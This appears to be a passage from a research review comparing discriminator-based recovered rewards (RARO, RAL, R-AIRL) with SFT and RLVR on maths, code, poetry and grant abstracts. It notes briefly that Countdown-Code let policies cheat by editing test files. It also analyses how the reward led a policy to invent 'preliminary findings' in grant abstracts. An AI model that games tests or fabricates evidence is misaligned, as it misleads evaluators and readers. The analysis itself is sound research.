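If the discriminator's best guess is right with probability $p$, guessing gives it an average reward of $p$, so declaring a tie is better whenever $p$ is below 0.55. When the policy's final answer is identical to the demonstrated one, no guess can be right more than half the time, so the discriminator's best verdict is a tie and the policy receives a reward of 0.6. When the answers differ and the discriminator can work out which is correct, the policy receives no reward.

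On DeepMath, Cai and colleagues discarded the worked solutions and kept only final answers such as "y = x". A good discriminator would work almost like an answer key there, but the trained discriminator was less exact. In their ablation experiments on DeepMath with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it settled at declaring a tie on about 70 per cent of pairs. That model's final accuracy was only 41.3 per cent, so the discriminator probably declared a tie on many pairs in which the policy's answer was wrong.

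The table gives accuracy in per cent, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B). The standard deviations are at most about two points.

| Task and model | Starting model | SFT on answers | SFT on answers with self-written reasoning | RARO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 12.5 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 34.5 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 32.3 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
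| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

RARO achieved 94 per cent of RLVR's improvement over the starting model on Countdown, and between 55 and 60 per cent on DeepMath at every model size. Countdown answers are much easier to check. Checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem again, and RARO's discriminator is no better at mathematics than the policy it's training.

The Countdown result is also the clearest sign that a recovered reward can teach a skill that the model barely has. The starting model solved one puzzle in 50. At that rate, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success about 28 per cent of the time, which gave early training some successes to reinforce. The trained model searches for a solution by trial and error. Asked to make 24 from 19, 11, 48 and 6, it wrote out 19 failed attempts, marking them "too high" or "too low", before it reached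 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). The SFT data held only finished expressions, so no demonstration contained this kind of search.

Cai and colleagues also tested the method that has no discriminator and instead rewards a reasoning trace by the probability the model gives the demonstrated answer after it. On Countdown, this barely changed the starting model's score, which ended at 2.2 per cent. On DeepMath, it scored 37.7, 43.1 and 49.3 per cent at the three model sizes, beating SFT at each. RARO scored higher than this method by 3.6 points for the smallest model, which could be chance, and by 8.2 for the largest. Some of RARO's advantage over SFT on mathematics therefore comes from letting the model practise reasoning, whatever the source of the reward.

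### Scoring one answer at a time

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). RAL keeps the discriminator separate from the policy, so the discriminator can be much larger.

1. The policy writes eight attempts at each problem, with reasoning. An attempt in the wrong format earns zero, and the discriminator never sees it.

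2. The discriminator reads the problem and one final answer. It writes no reasoning and outputs a single token, A for a demonstration or B for a model's answer. The probability it gives to A is the policy's whole reward.

3. GRPO updates the policy, with a KL penalty towards the starting model.

4. The discriminator trains as an ordinary classifier on the demonstrations and the policy's new answers. The program skips this step when the discriminator is already too far ahead of the policy.

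Unlike RARO's discriminator, this one doesn't have the demonstration beside it when it scores an answer. It has to judge from the problem alone.

On a problem with one right answer, a perfect discriminator of this kind would be a verifier. Suppose the demonstrators always give the right answer and the policy gives it with probability $q$. The discriminator's scores, from the same ratio as in the example of the poems, are then

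$$D(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+q}, \qquad D(\text{wrong}) = 0$$

A right answer gets a reward of 0.8 when the policy is right a quarter of the time, and 0.53 when it is right nine times in ten. The size of the reward doesn't matter, because GRPO standardises rewards within each group. Any two-valued reward that is higher for right answers gives the same update as a verifier's 1 and 0.

As the policy learned to multiply, the discriminator's accuracy at telling the policy's answers from demonstrations fell towards 50 per cent, but its scores still tracked errors. The formula also explains this pattern. If the policy is right 95 per cent of the time, nearly all its answers are identical to demonstrations, so even a perfect discriminator would classify only 52.5 per cent of a balanced batch correctly. It would still give every wrong answer a score of zero.

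Bou and colleagues tested RAL on three tasks. In the first, the policy multiplies two four-digit numbers. In the second, Countdown-Code, it edits a Python file so that an expression built from three or four given numbers equals a target number, and it could cheat by editing the file that tests the expression. In the third, it derives a molecule's formula from SMILES, a notation that writes the molecule as a line of text. For ethanol, the policy must derive C2H6O from CCO, which means counting hydrogen atoms that the notation leaves out.

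| Task and policy | SFT | RAL, discriminator the same size as the policy | RAL, larger discriminator | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0.6B | 0.5 | 86.1 | 94.9 (4B) | 93.8 |
| Countdown-Code, 1.7B | 44.9 | 71.8 | 87.8 (32B) | 85.8 |
| SMILES to formula, 8B | 94.5 | 77.3 | 81.6 (32B) | 67.9 |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about ±1 to ±3.5 points, so RAL's small leads over RLVR on multiplication and Countdown-Code count as ties. RAL also trained for longer than RLVR.

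The Countdown-Code scores are average rewards, not accuracies, because the scoring program gives 0.2 to a wrong answer in the right format. If every answer was in the right format, the policy's score of 87.8 means that it solved about 85 per cent of the puzzles, and SFT's 44.9 means that it solved about 31 per cent.

On SMILES, RAL clearly beat RLVR. Bou and colleagues suggest that this is because a verifier gives no signal when all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, while the discriminator can still score a near miss above a wild guess. A perfect discriminator would score both the same, so on this account the reward is useful partly because it is inexact. But partial credit can't be the whole explanation, because Bou and colleagues also ran a version that multiplied the discriminator's score by the verifier's, and it reached 77.6 per cent even though it gives every wrong answer zero,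 as RLVR does. The RLVR run may simply have been weak.

SFT beat both by a wide margin on SMILES. An 8-billion-parameter model can seemingly learn to count atoms in one pass, without written working, and for a skill like that SFT works better and takes far less compute.

### What a larger discriminator adds

Bou and colleagues varied only the size of the discriminator, keeping the policy and training settings fixed. On multiplication, the policy learned faster with larger discriminators. With the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter discriminators, it nearly matched RLVR after 2,000 steps and matched it by 3,000. On Countdown-Code, performance levelled off or got worse with the smaller discriminators, approached RLVR with the 14-billion one, and passed RLVR after 4,000 steps with the 32-billion one. Larger discriminators' scores also tracked the size of the policy's errors more closely.

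A larger model may be better at checking answers, which doesn't require doing the whole calculation. For example, the product of 1,234 and 5,678 must end in 2 and be near seven million, and a discriminator that checked only those two things would reject most wrong answers.

Memorisation could produce the same pattern. The multiplication run drew 128 problems a step from a set of 20,000, so it went through the set about 19 times in 3,000 steps. The Countdown-Code run had gone through its 15,000 problems about 17 times when the largest discriminator passed RLVR. Each time a problem appeared, its demonstrated answer was available to train the discriminator. A large discriminator could memorise many of those answers and act as a lookup table. That would help the policy on these tasks, because reasoning it learns on the training problems carries over to new ones, but it wouldn't help with essays,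 where a memorised demonstration is only one of many good responses. Testing the discriminator on problems it hasn't trained on would distinguish between the two explanations.

A large discriminator also complicates the comparison with SFT. The discriminator that did best on Countdown-Code had 32 billion parameters, about 19 times as many as the policy, and a model that size can solve many of these puzzles itself. A developer who has such a model could instead have it write worked solutions and fine-tune the policy on those. Runs with a discriminator the same size as the policy avoid this objection. They beat SFT easily on two of the three tasks but fell 8 to 14 points short of RLVR on those two.

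### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

R-AIRL, the method of Fanconi and colleagues, uses demonstrations that include worked reasoning.

1. The policy writes eight solutions to each question.

2. The training program sorts the policy's solutions into good and bad examples by matching their final answers, then adds the demonstrations to the good ones and the corrupted demonstrations to the bad ones.

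3. The discriminator learns to give a token a probability $D$ of belonging to a good solution, judging from the text up to that point. The token's reward is $\log(D/(1-D))$, which is about 2.2 when $D$ is 0.9 and −2.2 when it is 0.1. In the sparse and interval versions, a token without a score takes the next one that follows.

4. The program averages the rewards over each solution, and GRPO compares the averages within the group.

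The last step gives every token in a solution the same advantage, so R-AIRL's training doesn't reward or penalize individual reasoning steps, although a reader can use its scores to find a suspicious one. The three versions differ only in which scores they average.

The table gives accuracy in per cent with 95 per cent confidence intervals. For each row, it shows whichever version of R-AIRL did best.

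| Questions | Policy | SFT | Best R-AIRL | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 ± 1.6 | 85.8 ± 1.5 | 89.0 ± 1.5 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 ± 2.1 | 80.6 ± 1.6 | 83.3 ± 1.6 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 ± 1.7 | 90.4 ± 1.5 | 91.6 ± 1.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 ± 1.9 | 50.6 ± 1.9 | 53.5 ± 2.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 ± 1.9 | 43.3 ± 1.9 | 48.4 ± 2.0 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 55.6 ± 2.2 | 57.1 ± 2.2 |
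| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 ± 2.3 | 67.6 ± 2.4 | 69.2 ± 2.4 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 ± 2.0 | 77.6 ± 2.0 | 82.8 ± 2.1 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 ± 2.3 | 69.3 ± 2.6 | 71.8 ± 2.5 |

R-AIRL scores higher than SFT in seven of the nine rows. The sparse version alone is also ahead in seven, so the count doesn't come from picking the best of three versions. Only the three GSM8K gains, of about 14 to 16 points, are clearly larger than the uncertainty. The gains on MMLU-Pro and MedReason are around two points, and SFT is clearly ahead for Llama on MMLU-Pro. On AIME 2024 and 2025, two sets of much harder competition problems, Qwen3-4B scored between 2 and 5 per cent with either method.

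### Two tasks on which a discriminator taught little

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) mainly studied a reward that combines a discriminator with a verifier. For comparison, they also trained policies on the discriminator's score alone.

One of their tasks was repairing Python programs. The demonstrations were human fixes to 22,000 faulty programming-competition submissions, and the policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with no SFT on those fixes. The discriminator scored each proposed repair given the problem and the faulty program. Training on this score taught the policy to make small edits, as the human programmers did, but didn't raise the share of repairs that passed the tests. With the verifier included, accuracy rose from 50 to 65 per cent, so the policy had room to improve.

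Damani and colleagues conclude that style is easier to learn from demonstrations than correctness. A discriminator can easily detect that an edit is short, but to judge whether a program is correct, it has to work out what the program does on every input. The discriminator can do well for a long time by detecting that the model rewrites too much.

On Countdown-Code, their other relevant task, training on the discriminator alone did not meaningfully improve accuracy. Bou and colleagues matched RLVR on the same task, but the two experiments differed in nearly every other way.

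| | Damani and colleagues | Bou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy at the start | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after SFT on the demonstrations | Qwen3-1.7B, with its thinking mode on |
| Discriminator | 3B | 1.7B to 32B |
| Training | About 117 steps of 1,024 responses | 4,000 steps of 512 responses to pass RLVR |
| Longest response | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Demonstrations | By o4-mini, with 10 per cent cheating | By GPT-5.5, all checked by a program |
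| What the discriminator sees | Both files as the policy returned them | The expression, whether the tests changed, and the rules of the puzzle |

The discriminator's size can't be the main reason the results differ. Bou and colleagues' smallest discriminator was little more than half the size of Damani and colleagues', and the policy trained with it still reached an average reward of 71.8 per cent. Size helps explain the further rise to 87.8 per cent.

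Training length is a more plausible explanation. By the time Bou and colleagues' policy passed RLVR, it had generated about 17 times as many responses as Damani and colleagues' policy. Damani and colleagues also used the first 20 of their 117 steps to train only the discriminator. Cai and colleagues found that RARO needed more steps than RLVR on Countdown, because the discriminator must become informative before the policy can learn from it. The policy itself can learn quickly. Damani and colleagues' policy went from about 20 to 60 per cent in the same single pass through the data when the verifier was added to the reward. So if training length is the explanation, the discriminator was the part that needed more training.

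Bou and colleagues kept the starting model, the demonstrations and the discriminator's instructions the same in all their scaling runs, so those runs can't show whether these factors explain the rest of the difference. Any of the three could have a large effect. A policy that already reasons at length, with four times as much space to search in, will produce more correct expressions for a discriminator to reward. A discriminator whose prompt already contains the rules has less to learn. Running Damani and colleagues' setup for 4,000 steps would take little compute and would show how much of the difference comes from training longer.

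There is no comparable success on program repair. Bou and colleagues expect that once a policy matches the superficial features of the demonstrations, the discriminator must rely on deeper ones. If so, correctness would eventually have become the most useful remaining clue in a longer run. That's plausible, but the discriminator would still have to be able to tell correct programs from incorrect ones, and nobody has tested a larger discriminator on this task.

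People wrote only two sets of demonstrations in these experiments, the GSM8K solutions and the program repairs. The recovered reward produced a clear gain over SFT on one and no gain in accuracy on the other. The remaining demonstrations came from language models, answer keys or, for multiplication, a calculation.

### How much of a verifier was left in the training

When a question has one right answer, a correct demonstration contains that answer. R-AIRL sorts the policy's solutions by whether their answers match the demonstration's, which gives exactly the same sorting as RLVR. Fanconi and colleagues removed this matching rule in an experiment with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, so that the discriminator only separated demonstrations from the policy's solutions. Accuracy fell from 56 to 31 per cent, and the correlation between the reward and correctness fell from 0.47 to 0.18.

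Anyone with these demonstrations could therefore have run RLVR by comparing final answers, and RLVR scored higher than R-AIRL in all nine rows of the table. Passing the same information through a discriminator lost some of it each time. R-AIRL has the advantage of producing a reward that can rank new solutions, but it adds an unnecessary step to training a policy on questions like these.

RARO and RAL don't compare answers by program, so they are better tests of what a discriminator can learn. Both still used a verifier to select data. Cai and colleagues discarded Countdown puzzles that GPT-5 couldn't solve, and Bou and colleagues kept only Countdown-Code demonstrations that passed a program's checks. Bou and colleagues' prompt for judging products also describes the demonstrations as exact, and their Countdown-Code prompt says what makes a solution valid. A developer could write similar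 descriptions for many real tasks, so using them is fair, but the discriminator didn't infer the goal from examples alone. RAL also worked on SMILES, where the prompt contains no such hint.

All three groups also used correctness to decide which checkpoint to report. Fanconi and colleagues chose the checkpoint that did best on validation questions, as did Cai and colleagues. Bou and colleagues reported each run's best result on the evaluation set itself, which slightly favours RAL because its longer runs had more chances to score well by luck. On a task without a verifier, a developer would have to choose a checkpoint by some other measure. The recovered reward is a poor measure, since Fanconi and colleagues saw it keep rising in some runs while accuracy did not.

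### What the SFT models had to do without

The largest gaps between SFT and the recovered reward come from experiments in which SFT had only bare answers to learn from. The most extreme is Bou and colleagues' multiplication experiment, where the SFT model scored 0.5 per cent and the RAL policy scored 94.9 per cent. They fine-tuned the SFT model to state the product immediately and tested it with thinking switched off and a limit of 128 tokens, so it had to multiply four-digit numbers without written working. The RAL policy could write up to 2,048 tokens of working. The gap shows how much written working helps with long multiplication, but it is weak evidence about whether a recovered reward teaches better than SFT.

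The more useful baseline there is the starting model with thinking switched on, which Bou and colleagues' results table omits. Qwen3-0.6B could already think before answering, so some of the 94.9 per cent was presumably there before training. Cai and colleagues do report the starting model's results, and RARO beats it by 10 to 13 points on DeepMath, which is solid evidence that the recovered reward taught something.

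A fairer form of SFT would give the model reasoning to copy. Cai and colleagues tried this with explanations written by the starting model, which helped the 7-billion-parameter model on DeepMath but did badly almost everywhere else. These explanations may not show how to find the answer, because the model already knew it when writing them. A better supervised alternative, which none of these papers reports, is to have the model attempt each question many times without seeing the answer. The program keeps the attempts that reach the demonstrated answer, and SFT trains on those. This uses the demonstrations as an answer key, as R-AIRL does, but needs no discriminator.

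In Fanconi and colleagues' experiments, SFT had full worked solutions, so it did not have that handicap. The recovered reward's advantage over SFT mostly disappears in these experiments, except on GSM8K. Even there, the gain over SFT may not be a gain over the starting model, for which Fanconi and colleagues give no score. GSM8K's human solutions are short, and copying them may have taught the models to show less working than they otherwise would. SFT slightly lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath, and a larger drop on GSM8K would make R-AIRL look successful even if it had not improved on the starting model. Evaluating the starting models on GSM8K would show whether it had.

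### Where the training started

Every policy in these experiments started as a model that its developer had already post-trained. Cai and colleagues chose instruction-tuned models to focus on reasoning rather than basic language use, and picked the Qwen2.5 family because its developers hadn't trained it to reason at length. Fanconi and colleagues made a similar choice. Bou and colleagues used Qwen3 models, which already had a thinking mode. Damani and colleagues also started from instruction-tuned models, and for Countdown-Code they added SFT on the task's demonstrations.

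None of the four papers reports a run from a raw pretrained model, so their results don't show that a model could do without SFT altogether. Instruction tuning had already taught the models they used to treat a prompt as a question and to put the answer in the requested place.

Starting from a raw model would make early training much harder. In RAL, an answer in the wrong format gets no reward, so a group of eight malformed answers gives the policy no learning signal. Even if a few answers had the right format, the discriminator could probably distinguish them easily from demonstrations and score them all near zero. RLVR also gets no signal from a group of malformed answers, but its verifier gives full reward to the first correct answer. A discriminator has to learn to recognise that answer while nearly everything the policy writes is easy to reject for reasons other than correctness.

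## Can the recovered reward alone improve open-ended writing?

The recovered reward alone can improve open-ended writing, if language-model judges are reliable. They judged that models trained only on a recovered reward wrote much better poems and more convincing grant abstracts than SFT models did, but only slightly better short stories. Only the grant experiment used human judges, and they never saw the SFT model's abstracts.

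### Many examples and no answer key

Cai and colleagues built RARO for tasks that, like open-ended writing, have plenty of good published examples but no verifier. *StoryAlign* (2026), a paper on reward models for fiction, describes writing tasks as inherently subjective, with no standard solutions.

The lack of a verifier also makes the results hard to check. After training on multiplication or Countdown, researchers could count correct answers, but for a poem they usually ask a language model which of two texts is better, or which one a person wrote. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which trains a reward to recognise expert writing, found that off-the-shelf judges systematically underrate expert human writing relative to fluent model prose. They can also miss visible oddities. Adding simple rewards for sentence length, paragraphing and semicolons moved the model's text back towards human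 habits, but language-model rubric scores didn't change.

### Poems, with GPT-5 as the judge

Cai and colleagues used about 40,000 English poems from the Poetry Foundation. GPT-5 wrote a short prompt to fit each poem, such as a request for free verse about a child's fragmented memory of a father leaving, and the original poem served as the demonstration. They kept 256 poems for testing. GPT-5 scored each model's poem from 1 to 7, and they rescaled the scores to 0 to 100. GPT-5 also chose between the model's poem and the human one, which gave the win rates. The standard deviations are at most 2.6 points for the win rates and 1.2 for the scores.

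| Training | Win rate, 1.5B (%) | Win rate, 3B (%) | Win rate, 7B (%) | Score, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 54.0 |
| SFT | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 65.4 |
| SFT with self-written reasoning | 0.8 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 57.7 |
| Three rounds of DPO after SFT, best round | 0.0 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 66.5 |
| Reward from the human poem's probability | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 55.4 |
| RARO | 7.8 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 77.3 |

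At 7 billion parameters, GPT-5 preferred RARO's poem to the human one 64 times out of 256, and the SFT model's poem 15 times. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. Still, GPT-5 chose the human poem over RARO's about three times in four, and RARO led SFT in the separate scores by about 0.7 points on the original seven-point scale.

RARO's policy writes a plan before the poem, such as listing sensory details to include or choosing free verse. Planning alone doesn't explain the result, because the prompt already asks for careful thought and the starting model almost never won. Rewarding plans that made the human poem more probable didn't help much either, although the same method had beaten SFT on DeepMath. That method suits short answers better than poems, which have many acceptable versions.

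The DPO rounds, like SPIN, trained the SFT model to prefer demonstrations to its own responses, and the results were erratic. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell from 48.6 after the first round to 10.3 after the second. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 69.8 after its third round, close to RARO's 71.9 at that size, but its win rate was much lower than RARO's.

It's less clear how much of RARO's gain came from the human poems. The discriminator is prompted to act as an "expert poetry critic and professor of creative writing", and in the printed example it judges each poem on its fit to the prompt and its literary merit, much as GPT-5 did in the evaluation. A model that can already judge poetry to some extent could improve its own writing this way without learning anything from the human poems. *Rubric Curriculum RL* shows that such improvement is possible. Its reward came from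 the model's own judgements, and human evaluators preferred the trained model's creative writing to Qwen3-4B's 70.5 per cent of the time. Cai and colleagues could have separated the effect of the human poems from that of the model's existing judgement by training against a critic that had never learned from the poems, but they report no such run.

The critic's written reasons reveal little about what it learned. In the paper's Countdown example, it works through the arithmetic of both answers. In the poetry example, it chooses one poem partly for its "more static and inventive feeling", which barely explains the choice. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't extract a stable rubric from the critic, and that it may favor very different answers at different points in training.

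Poetry training was also less stable than mathematics training. The policy and critic rewards oscillated, and the validation score fluctuated around an upward trend, so the choice of checkpoint mattered. Checkpoints for every method were apparently chosen using GPT-5's scores on validation poems. This makes the comparison fair, but the reported model depended on an outside judge of quality as well as on the recovered reward.

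### Grant abstracts, with expert judges

Bou and colleagues applied RAL to a more practical kind of writing. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) publishes the title and abstract of each project it funds. The policy, Qwen3-32B, had to write a plausible abstract from the title alone. The discriminator was a much larger model with 235 billion parameters. The demonstrations were about 20,000 real abstracts from the 2026 fiscal year.

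They evaluated the abstracts on 128 titles held out of training. Each evaluator saw a title with its real abstract and a generated one, and had to identify the generated one. The fooling rate is the share of comparisons in which the evaluator wrongly picked the real abstract, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The evaluators were five language models and a group of people who held or were studying for biomedical PhDs. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

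| Writer of the abstract | Language-model judges fooled (%) | Human experts fooled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | At most 4 | 44 |
| Qwen3-32B after SFT | 4 ± 4 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-32B after RAL | 35 ± 8 | 55 ± 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 ± 3 | 37 ± 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 ± 3 | 27 ± 8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 ± 3 | 21 ± 7 |

The language-model judges' verdicts are strong evidence that the model learned something from the recovered reward that it didn't learn from SFT on the same abstracts. Both methods started from the same model, and the 31-point gap between them is several times the uncertainty. None of the five judges was the discriminator used in training, so RAL's policy hadn't merely learned one model's weaknesses.

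The human results are weaker evidence about the effect of training. The untrained model already fooled the experts 44 per cent of the time, so it had little room to improve before they were only guessing. The paper doesn't give the number of experts, but the width of the intervals suggests roughly 120 comparisons for each writer. With samples of that size, a rise from 44 to 55 per cent could be chance. SFT might also have produced a similar rise, but the SFT model has no human score to compare. The experts did find RAL's abstracts harder to spot than those of the three frontier models, but RAL's policy had trained on thousands of NIH abstracts and the frontier models hadn't. Showing the frontier models a few real abstracts in the prompt would have made the comparison fairer.

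The result also depends on when training stopped. The fooling rate passed every baseline within 500 steps, but later dropped and recovered several times. To steady the training, Bou and colleagues kept showing the discriminator old outputs from the policy and calculated rewards with a slowly updated copy of the discriminator, but the swings remained.

### What a fooled judge measures

A fooling rate measures how hard it is to tell generated text from the demonstrations, not how good the text is. The untrained Qwen3-32B fooled experts more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash did. Qwen3-32B is a much weaker model, so the frontier models' abstracts were probably easier to spot because they had a recognisable style or were tidier than real ones, not because they were worse grant proposals. On this measure, a mediocre abstract in the usual style would score higher than an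 excellent one in an unusual style.

The rate also depends on the judge. The same untrained model fooled the experts in 44 per cent of comparisons and the language-model judges in at most 4 per cent. Bou and colleagues suggest that language models may detect subtle differences that people miss, but didn't test this. A rate near 50 per cent can therefore mean either that the text is very close to real text or that the judge isn't very good at telling them apart.

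Truth is a more serious problem, because neither the discriminator nor the evaluators could check it. Bou and colleagues print two generated abstracts that fooled all five language models and most of the human experts. One, on acute kidney injury, reports that "our preliminary studies demonstrated" a greater benefit in mice than that of a drug already in clinical development. The other reports discovering that a protein called Zfp335 is critical to young blood stem cells, and offers preliminary data that it works poorly in old ones. The model had only a title for each abstract, and no studies or data. The real project behind the first title concerned a different kind of nanoparticle from the one in the generated abstract.

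The reward encourages this kind of invention. Suppose 60 per cent of real abstracts cite preliminary findings and 20 per cent of the policy's do. Judging on that trait alone, a perfect discriminator would give an abstract that cites findings a score of

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.2}=0.75,$$

and one that cites none a score of $0.4/(0.4+0.8)$, or about 0.33. Real applicants cite findings because they have them. The discriminator sees only the title and the abstract, so a true finding and a made-up one look the same, and the policy earns more by making one up. Bou and colleagues observed that later outputs built their hypotheses on "purported preliminary findings", and counted this among the signs that the scientific argument had become more coherent.

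The task made some invention almost unavoidable, because a title alone doesn't contain enough detail for a convincing grant abstract. Bou and colleagues propose giving the policy and the discriminator the same real research results, so that an invented finding would conflict with the discriminator's input. Until someone runs that experiment, the 35 and 55 per cent figures are evidence of skilful imitation but give no reason to trust the content.

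Asking GPT-5 which of two poems was better comes closer to measuring quality. A bias towards fluent model prose, like the one *Aligning Autoresearch* describes, would inflate all the win rates against human poets. But it probably doesn't explain RARO's lead, because the starting model's poems came purely from the model's own habits and almost never won. Having a panel of poetry readers compare RARO's poems directly with the SFT model's would test this better than using another language model.

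### Stories, where the gain was small

Damani and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,000 highly rated stories that people posted on Reddit in reply to writing prompts. They first ran SFT, then trained the SFT model on a discriminator's score alone. GPT-5.5 compared 200 generated stories with the human ones. It also labelled each story on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing, to let the researchers measure how far each model's mix of stories was from the human mix. If the only difference were that 30 per cent of a model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of the human ones, the distance on that feature would be 0.2.

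SFT made the stories worse. It lowered their win rate against human stories and, more surprisingly, made their mix of features less human, even though it trained the model only to copy human stories. The SFT stories looked human on the surface but lost coherence and repeated themselves. In the printed example, a man who builds a portal to a land of elves and dwarves takes a deep breath five times, and his heart swells with joy three times.

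Damani and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors, since a model that repeats itself once is more likely to do it again. The poetry results fit that explanation, because SFT helped there and the poems are much shorter than the stories. But the two experiments also used different models and data, so length may not be the reason. An 8-billion-parameter model may also be unable to reproduce the full variety of 25,000 human stories, and the supervised loss could lead it to attempt styles it can't sustain.

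Training on the discriminator's score kept the stories close to the human mix of features but raised the win rate only marginally. The model had plenty of room to improve. Its win rate rose from 2 to 22 per cent when the researchers added a reward that didn't come from the demonstrations, which required a Gemini model to prefer the generated story to the human one.

Several differences could explain why a discriminator alone did so much more for poems and grant abstracts. The story policy began from the SFT checkpoint, whose writing was repetitive, while RARO and RAL began from models that had not been through SFT on the new demonstrations. The story policy also wrote without planning, and its discriminator read short descriptions of the stories instead of the stories. Training was also brief. One pass through the prompts takes about 195 steps, and the first 20 trained only the discriminator,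 whereas the policy that wrote the printed grant abstracts had trained for about 2,100 steps with the same number of responses per step.

The discriminator's size is unlikely to be the main reason, because RARO's smaller models improved at poetry with a critic no larger than themselves. The starting model seems the most promising explanation to investigate, but nobody has reported training on these stories from the original instruction-tuned model with the discriminator alone.

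### Matching features without a discriminator

A different method avoids training a discriminator at all. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, freeze a copy of the starting model and use its internal activations as a numerical description $\phi$ of a piece of text. The policy writes several continuations $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_n$ of the same opening, and each earns a reward by comparison with the demonstrated continuation $y$. In its basic form, the reward is

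$$r_j = 2\,\phi(\hat y_j)^\top\Big(\phi(y)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j'\neq j}\phi(\hat y_{j'})\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the demonstration's features minus the average features of the policy's other attempts. Ziebart and colleagues used the same kind of difference to adjust the reward weights in their model of taxi drivers, but here it is used directly as the weights. If every feature vector has length one, a continuation that matches the demonstration receives a reward of 2 when the other attempts are unrelated to it, and 0 when they all match it too. The reward therefore shrinks as the policy grows more like the demonstrations, much as a discriminator's does. The features are thousands of numbers from inside a language model, so nobody has to choose them by hand.

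Jelassi and colleagues compared this method with SFT on programming and translation. They scored the programs by running tests, so those results don't depend on a judge's taste. They started from pretrained models without instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-1.5B for code and Llama-3.2-1B for translation. The table gives the percentage of programming problems solved when the model always picks the most likely next token.

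| Training data | Starting model | SFT | Feature matching | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 programming questions with solutions | 48.4 | 48.3 | 54.8 | 53.5 |
| 40,000 samples of raw Python code | 47.3 | 50.4 | 54.8 | Not possible |

The second row is closer to open-ended writing because raw code comes with no instructions or tests to train on. In translation, the gain over SFT was small for news and general text but larger for Reddit comments full of slang and typos, where a standard quality score rose from 0.703 to 0.737.

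Training for the main results can include a supervised loss alongside the reward, but Jelassi and colleagues also set that loss's weight to zero on the programming questions. Accuracy barely changed, so the gain over SFT doesn't depend on the supervised loss. More surprisingly, feature matching alone predicted held-out demonstrations better than SFT did, even though SFT trains directly for that prediction. The SFT model evidently hadn't learned everything it could from the demonstrations, and a better SFT run might close part of the gap.

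The experiment is weaker evidence about stories or essays because, during training, the policy continued real texts from the training data only eight tokens at a time. This helps explain why a raw pretrained model worked, since it never had to produce a whole answer in the right format. The benefit lasted when the model later wrote longer passages, but eight tokens are too few to show whether an argument holds together or a plot reaches an ending.

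It's also unclear how much the features capture meaning. Replacing the frozen 1.5-billion-parameter network with a 7-billion one made little difference, and a network with random weights did only modestly worse. In RAL, though, larger discriminators improved results on the tasks with checkable answers. Much of the benefit of feature matching may therefore come from training on the model's own continuations with frequent, detailed feedback, which could make sentences flow better without improving the story.

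## Should supervised fine-tuning come before reward learning, run alongside it, or be left out?

A short SFT stage before reward learning probably helps when the demonstrations show everything the model should write. When they contain only answers and the task needs reasoning, it's better to leave SFT out. Both conclusions are tentative because only one experiment seems to have trained a language model on a recovered reward with and without SFT first. Most research on the order of the stages uses rewards from a verifier instead. Unlike a discriminator's rewards, these don't depend on how closely the policy's responses resemble the demonstrations.

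### What an SFT stage supplies

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a search agent that needed SFT first, because a model that has never seen a tool's format won't produce it. If one response in 1,000 has the right format, fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight responses will contain one. If SFT raises the rate to one in 20, about a third of groups will. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls SFT essential when a model can't produce enough good responses by itself, but warns that SFT may weaken its generalisation.

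Li and Liu distinguish good responses that are merely rare, which repeated sampling will find, from those that require a series of unlikely steps, which ordinary sampling can't reliably produce. Demonstrations that show the steps can make the second kind likely enough to sample, and reward training can then make them more frequent.

A discriminator also needs the policy's responses to overlap with the demonstrations. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, consider a discriminator that learns to score each demonstration above the policy's response to the same prompt. They prove that the best possible score is

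$$r^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. The proof assumes that the demonstrators and the policy both give every response some probability. Suppose instead that every demonstration has section headings and none of the policy's responses do. The discriminator can tell them apart by the headings alone, so it has little reason to learn about the content. It may then give eight responses to one prompt almost identical scores. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns even tiny, meaningless differences into full-sized advantages. SFT would teach the policy to write headings, and the discriminator would have to find a more useful difference.

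### Reward learning with and without a warm-up

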